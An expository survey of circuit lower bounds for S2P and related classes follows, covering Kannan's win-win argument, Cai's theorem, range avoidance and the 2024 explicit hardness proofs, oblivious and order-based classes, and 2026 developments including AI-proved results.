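Suppose first that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits. Then SAT is outside SIZE(n^k) for every k. SAT is also in S2P, because S2P contains P^NP. So S2P is not contained in SIZE(n^k) for any k.

If SAT does have polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy equals S2P. H_k is then in S2P, and by the counting argument it is outside SIZE(n^k).

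Complexity theorists call this a *win-win argument*. Lipton compares it to a proof by the number theorist John Littlewood, who showed that a theorem holds both if the Riemann hypothesis is true and if it is false.

The argument gives two candidates for the hard language but doesn't show which one works. SAT is in S2P, but nobody has proved that it is hard. The proof shows that H_k is hard, but places it in S2P only if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. Combining the two into one language, made up of the strings 0x with x ∈ SAT and 1x with x ∈ H_k, doesn't solve the problem. The combined language is hard, but if SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, it may be outside S2P because H_k may be. Most theorists expect that SAT has no such circuits, in which case SAT itself is a hard language in S2P.

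Before 2024, nobody could prove even a superlinear lower bound for any particular language in S2P, as Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025) point out in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*.

For Σ2, Beame gets around the problem by applying the Karp–Lipton rewriting with a fixed bound on the size of the circuits that solve the inner NP questions. The rewritten formula defines a Σ2 language whether or not circuits of this size exist. If they do, the rewriting preserves the hard language. If they don't, the NP language behind the inner questions is itself hard. Combining the rewritten language with this NP language gives an explicit Σ2 language outside SIZE(n^k).

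The same repair can fail for S2P. Fixing a size bound for the search circuits in the direct game would give a definite verifier, but if SAT needs larger circuits than the bound allows, the prover with the true table f_n may have no search circuit that can expose every earlier table. It is then possible that neither prover has an irrefutable certificate. If so, the verifier breaks the S2P promise on that input and does not define a language in S2P. This problem does not arise for Σ2, because every formula with two quantifiers defines a Σ2 language.

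The case split also weakens the bound. H_k is hard at every large enough length, but if SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, it follows only that SAT is hard at infinitely many lengths. SAT could still have small circuits at most lengths. Lipton looked for an explicit Σ2 language that is hard at every length and reported in 2010 that he could not construct one.

### How far this is from P/poly

The two cases also show that S2P is contained in P/poly if and only if NP is. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT is a language in S2P outside P/poly. If SAT does have them, so does every language in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in S2P, because circuits for SAT can replace the quantifiers one at a time. A proof that either class is not contained in P/poly would therefore also show that P ≠ NP.

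No such transfer is available for a fixed exponent. If it were, Kannan's theorem would already give a superlinear circuit lower bound for NP, as Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams observe in *Fixed-Polynomial Size Circuit Bounds*. Replacing a quantifier with a SAT circuit increases the size polynomially. This preserves membership in P/poly, but it can turn a circuit with n² gates into one with n^20.

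### What Cai's theorem adds

The proof of the lower bound uses only that S2P contains NP and that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to S2P if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. It doesn't use Cai's theorem. The same argument works for any class with these two properties, so every improvement of the Karp–Lipton theorem to a smaller class that contains NP also improves Kannan's bound.

Kannan proved the bound for Σ2 ∩ Π2. In the 1990s, Köbler and Watanabe proved it for ZPP^NP, using a collapse to that class that follows from the circuit-learning algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues. Sengupta's collapse gave the bound for S2P. Without Cai's theorem, the last two results would be separate improvements on Kannan's, since nobody would know whether ZPP^NP or S2P contained the other.

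Since S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP, a language in S2P without circuits of size n^k is also a language in ZPP^NP without such circuits. The bound for S2P therefore implies the one for ZPP^NP. The same is true of the collapses. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then

PH = S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP ⊆ PH,

so all three classes are equal. This gives a second proof of the collapse to ZPP^NP, in which Sengupta's game and Cai's loop replace the learning algorithm.

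The S2P versions are at least as strong as the older ones, and strictly stronger unless ZPP^NP equals S2P. Gajulapalli and colleagues credit the circuit lower bound for S2P to the 2007 journal version of Cai's paper.

### Why the argument stops short of P^NP

The natural next target is P^NP, which lies inside S2P and contains NP. If the hierarchy collapsed to P^NP whenever SAT had polynomial-size circuits, the case split would give a lower bound for P^NP as well. Cai notes that the Karp–Lipton theorem cannot be improved this far in some relativized world, citing work by Hans Heller and Christopher Wilson from the mid-1980s.

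In Wilson's world, as Aaronson describes it, the additional oracle gives P^NP linear-size circuits. NP then has linear-size circuits too, and Sengupta's game still works with the oracle, so the hierarchy equals S2P. Kannan's counting argument also still works, so the hierarchy contains languages that need more than n² gates. P^NP contains none of these languages, so the hierarchy, and therefore S2P, is strictly larger than P^NP there.

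Wilson's world limits the available proof techniques, but it doesn't show that P^NP has small circuits in the real world. Under the circuit assumption that Shaltiel and Umans used to derandomize Cai's algorithm, S2P equals P^NP, so the bound would apply to P^NP too. An unconditional proof for P^NP needs a step that fails in Wilson's world, and the proof for S2P has no such step.

*Relations and Equivalences Between Circuit Lower Bounds and Karp-Lipton Theorems* shows that any proof that P^NP is outside SIZE(n^k) for every k would also establish a weak theorem of the Karp–Lipton type. In this sense, even a more direct proof of the bound for P^NP could not avoid collapse theorems.

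## Explicit hard functions and lower bounds for classes inside S2P

The case split proves that S2P contains a hard language but doesn't show which of two candidates it is. In 2024 theorists found a proof that constructs a specific hard language. In this proof, the provers and the verifier determine a single hard truth table for each input length, whether or not SAT has small circuits.

### Range avoidance

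*Range avoidance* is the problem of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs. The circuit must have more output bits than input bits, so such a string always exists. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits and 101 output bits produces at most half of all 101-bit strings.

The *truth table generator* is a circuit that reads the description of another circuit, with n inputs and at most s gates, and outputs that circuit's truth table, which has 2^n bits. If the descriptions are shorter than 2^n bits, the generator never outputs some 2^n-bit strings. Each of these strings is the truth table of a hard function, meaning one that no circuit with at most s gates computes.

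For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 bits. In one encoding that Gajulapalli and colleagues describe, a circuit with 45,000 gates takes about 1.01 million bits, so any string that is not the truth table of an encoded circuit defines a function on 20-bit inputs that needs more than 45,000 gates. For large n, we can take s = 2^n/n, which is close to the most gates that any function needs.

A random string solves the problem at least half the time, and one NP query can check whether it does. But another run would probably find a different string, and a language must have one fixed truth table for each input length.

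### Single-valued algorithms

A *single-valued S2P algorithm* uses two provers to compute one fixed string. As in Canetti's version of S2P, both provers argue for the same correct answer. Hitchcock (2026), in *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time*, gives the following definition. On input x, a polynomial-time verifier reads certificates π₁ and π₂ and outputs a string. The algorithm computes the string w if

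- some π₁ makes the verifier output w for every π₂, and
- some π₂ makes the verifier output w for every π₁.

Cai's theorem applies to these algorithms too. Deciding whether a given bit of w is 1 is an S2P problem, so Cai's loop can find w bit by bit. This gives a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle that outputs either w or "don't know".

### A search that two provers can summarise

In 2024, Lijie Chen, Shuichi Hirahara and Hanlin Ren proved their lower bound with a single-valued S2P algorithm for range avoidance. They needed one bit of advice for each input length, which Zeyong Li removed the same year. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) notes that both proofs use a reduction by Emil Jeřábek and Oliver Korten.

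The idea is easiest to see for a circuit C that doubles its input, from m bits to 2m. (We can chain copies of a circuit that adds fewer bits.) Take a binary tree with an m-bit string at each leaf, arranged so that the pairs of neighbouring leaves run through all 2m-bit strings in order. Then label the other nodes, finishing both subtrees below a node, left before right, before labelling the node itself:

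- Join the labels of the node's two children into a 2m-bit string.
- If C outputs this string on some input, label the node with the first such input in numerical order.
- If C never outputs it, stop. The joined string is the answer.

The search must stop, because the pairs of leaves include every string that C misses. The answer depends only on C.

The tree has exponentially many nodes, but applying C to a node's label recovers the labels of its children. The top label of a finished subtree therefore determines every label below it, and at most 2m + 2 labels describe all the work done by the time the search stops. Each prover submits these labels and the node where it claims the search stops.

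The verifier goes to the earlier of the two claimed stopping nodes and computes the labels each prover gives that node's children. If the labels match and both provers stop there, they agree on the answer. If the labels match but one prover stops later, that prover wins, because its label for the node is an input on which C outputs the string the other prover claims C never outputs.

If the labels of some child differ, the verifier moves down to that child and uses C to compute the labels below it. It repeats this until it reaches either a leaf, where the prover with the correct string wins, or a node whose children have matching labels, where the prover with the smaller label wins. In the second case, both labels are inputs that produce the same string.

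A truthful prover always wins or agrees with its opponent. Its leaves are correct, and every other label is the first possible one. An opponent who claims a later stop can't match the truthful labels below the true stopping node, because no input of C produces the string there. The verifier follows a single path down the tree, so it evaluates C only polynomially many times.

For example, let C(0) = 01 and C(1) = 00, so C misses 10 and 11. The pairs of leaves are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first pair gets the label 1 and the second gets 0. Their parent joins these labels into 10, which C never outputs, so the search stops and returns 10.

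Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the search continues to the last pair and outputs 11. The prover must give the parent some label, say 0. Since C(0) = 01, the first pair would then have the label 0 instead of 1. The verifier moves down to that pair and applies C to both labels. The dishonest label gives the leaves 0 and 1, but the actual leaves are 0 and 0, so the honest prover wins.

### Near-maximum hardness in exponential time

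S2E is the version of S2P in which the certificates may have length 2^(O(n)) and the verifier may run for time 2^(O(n)). This is enough time to run the algorithm on the truth table generator. Let f_n be the truth table the algorithm computes. The hard language contains an n-bit string x if f_n has a 1 in the position given by x. By Li's theorem, this language needs circuits of size greater than 2^n/n for every large enough n.

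Kannan had proved a bound of this size at the third level of the exponential version of the polynomial hierarchy. S2E lies inside the second level, where the problem had been open for decades.

Li proved that S2E contains a language of near-maximum hardness. In May 2026 Hitchcock proved that such languages are *typical* in S2E, in a sense defined by a game. A language can be written as an infinite sequence of bits, one for each string in order, recording whether that string belongs to the language. Two players take turns extending a finite prefix of such a sequence. The first player may use any strategy, but the second must use one that a single-valued S2P algorithm can compute.

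The second player can make the resulting language hard at infinitely many lengths, whatever the first player does. On each turn, it fills in zeros to complete the current input length, then appends the hard truth table for the next length. Languages with circuits of size 2^n/n therefore form a *meager* set in S2E, the topological counterpart of a negligible set.

However, a meager set need not have probability zero. Hitchcock leaves open whether P/poly has measure zero in S2E, which would make P/poly languages rare in this second sense.

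### Applying the hard function to a short prefix

To get a bound for S2P itself, we apply the hard function to a short prefix of the input. For a fixed k, let ℓ be (k + 2) log n, rounded up. An n-bit string belongs to the new language if f_ℓ is 1 on the string's first ℓ bits. The truth table of f_ℓ has about n^(k+2) entries, so the verifier runs in polynomial time. As with H_k, the language is at least as hard as f_ℓ, so it needs more than n^(k+1) gates for large enough n.

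For k = 2 and n = 1,000, the prefix has 40 bits. The encoding from the 20-bit example shows that f_40 needs more than 26 billion gates, well above n³, which is one billion.

In the direct game for H_k, the provers needed small circuits for SAT. Here the labels in the tree replace those circuits, so the new language is in S2P unconditionally. Unlike the case split, this proof gives an explicit language that is hard at every large enough input length.

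Gajulapalli and colleagues use a closely related language, defined by the first entries of the full truth table. They show that a verifier running in time n^(5k) is enough for a language that needs circuits with more than n^k gates.

### When certificates depend only on the input length

In these constructions, the provers' best certificates depend on n but not on x. The hard languages therefore belong to a subclass of S2P called *oblivious symmetric polynomial time* (O2P). A language is in O2P if, for each n, one yes-prover certificate is irrefutable on every n-bit input in the language and one no-prover certificate is irrefutable on every other n-bit input.

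O2P lies inside P/poly, because a circuit can have both certificates built in and run the verifier. The old proof therefore doesn't work for O2P. It uses SAT as the hard language when SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, but in that case SAT is not in O2P. Chakaravarthy and Roy showed in 2006 that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to O2P if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, but the lower bound took nearly two more decades.

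The bound also shows that verifiers with more time can decide more languages. An O2P language whose verifier runs in time t has circuits of size about t log t. The range avoidance proof gives another language that needs larger circuits, and its verifier needs only slightly more than t⁴ time. Gajulapalli and colleagues reduce this to t^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 with a padding argument, but that argument doesn't give an explicit language.

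Time hierarchy theorems are hard to prove for classes defined by a promise. The usual proof lists all machines of a given kind and constructs a language that differs from the language of each machine, but there is no general way to tell which verifiers keep the promise. The proof here instead uses a language that no circuit of a given size can compute. Every O2P language with a faster verifier has circuits of that size, so the hard language differs from all of them.

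### Classes defined by linear orders

Korten and Toniann Pitassi introduced L2P in 2024. For each input x, a polynomial-time test defines a linear order on strings of some polynomial length, and x is in the language exactly when the first string in this order starts with 1. L2P lies inside S2P because each prover can submit a string, and the verifier can output the first bit of whichever comes earlier in the order. The prover arguing for the correct answer can always win by submitting the first string.

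L2P contains NP. Given a formula φ, we can order the strings so that those of the form 1a, where a satisfies φ, come first, followed by all strings that start with 0, and then the rest. The first string in this order starts with 1 exactly when φ is satisfiable. Korten and Pitassi proved that L2P contains languages outside SIZE(n^k) for every k. Hirsch and Volkovich later showed that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to L2P if SAT has small circuits.

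OMIN uses linear orders that are oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the input length n. A fast *decoder* uses the first string in this order, μ_n, to decide every n-bit input. OMIN lies inside O2P, since both provers can submit μ_n, and inside P/poly, since a circuit can have μ_n built in. Hirsch, Volkovich and Ryan Williams proved the fixed-polynomial lower bound for OMIN in 2026.

In November 2026 Hirsch and Volkovich proved the collapse to OMIN. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then so does every language in the hierarchy, and we can consider the first correct circuit for each input length n. Each bit of this circuit depends only on n, and deciding whether it is 1 is a problem in the hierarchy, which equals L2P under the assumption. The first string in some order therefore gives the bit. Combining these orders produces a single order whose first string describes the whole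 circuit, and the decoder runs this circuit on the input x.

Hirsch and Volkovich also define OM, which lies inside OMIN. For a problem in OM, a generator computes an advice string from the input length n with a restricted oracle for Merlin–Arthur problems, a tester certifies the string without seeing the input x, and a decoder uses the string to decide x.

| Class | The certificates, order or advice depend on | Collapse if SAT has small circuits | Bound of n^k for every k |
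|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | the input | Sengupta | Cai |
| L2P | the input | Hirsch and Volkovich | Korten and Pitassi |
| O2P | only its length | Chakaravarthy and Roy | Gajulapalli and colleagues |
| OMIN | only its length | Hirsch and Volkovich | Hirsch, Volkovich and Williams |
| OM | only its length | Hirsch and Volkovich | open |

Hirsch and Volkovich know of no class smaller than OMIN with both properties. A lower bound for OM would also give one for ZPP^ONP, the version of ZPP^NP whose oracle answers only those NP problems in which all "yes" inputs of the same length share a certificate.

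### P^NP and NP at the end of 2026

None of these results gives an n^k bound for P^NP or NP. Hirsch and Volkovich prove one for P^NP, assuming that a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle can count approximately. Chukhin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that no such bound was known for NP.

AI systems proved several related results that autumn. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which is faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Chukhin and colleagues note that, by known connections between SAT algorithms and circuits, E^NP therefore contains a language that needs on the order of n√(log n) gates at infinitely many input lengths. This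 was the first superlinear bound for E^NP, but it is much smaller than the 2^n/n bound known for S2E.

Chukhin and colleagues also proved that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that NE, the class of languages with nondeterministic algorithms running in time 2^(O(n)), needs circuits of size 2^n/(2n). This would imply an n^k circuit lower bound for NP for every k. The second is a version of VP ≠ VNP, meaning that certain sums of exponentially many terms have no small circuits built from addition and multiplication.

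Later in November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP. The second statement is therefore true, so the either-or theorem no longer implies anything about NE or NP. Fortnow explains in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that this result does not separate classes defined by Boolean circuits, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker.

A paper that OpenAI released on 24 November went further for Boolean circuits. Its main result concerns matrix multiplication, but Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that it also implies a bound for *element distinctness*, the problem of checking whether all items in a list are different. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof of the step to ordinary circuits, the problem needs on the order of n(log n)^η gates for some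 η > 0, where n is the total number of bits in the list. The proof does not give a value for η.

Element distinctness is in P, so this bound improves on the 3.5n record for P. It also shows that P, NP and P^NP all contain languages outside SIZE(n), which settles the case k = 1. But n(log n)^η grows more slowly than n^1.01, so the bound does not settle the case k = 2.

Experts disagree about how soon stronger results will follow. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. A week later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he still did not expect to live to see one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that Zamir suggested the odds of a proof might have risen from 1% to 5%.

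A proof that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would settle the n^k question for NP. A proof that P = NP would also settle it, because NP would then equal the polynomial hierarchy, which contains the hard languages by Kannan's theorem. A proof that P ≠ NP might not settle it, because SAT could still have small circuits that no fast algorithm can find.
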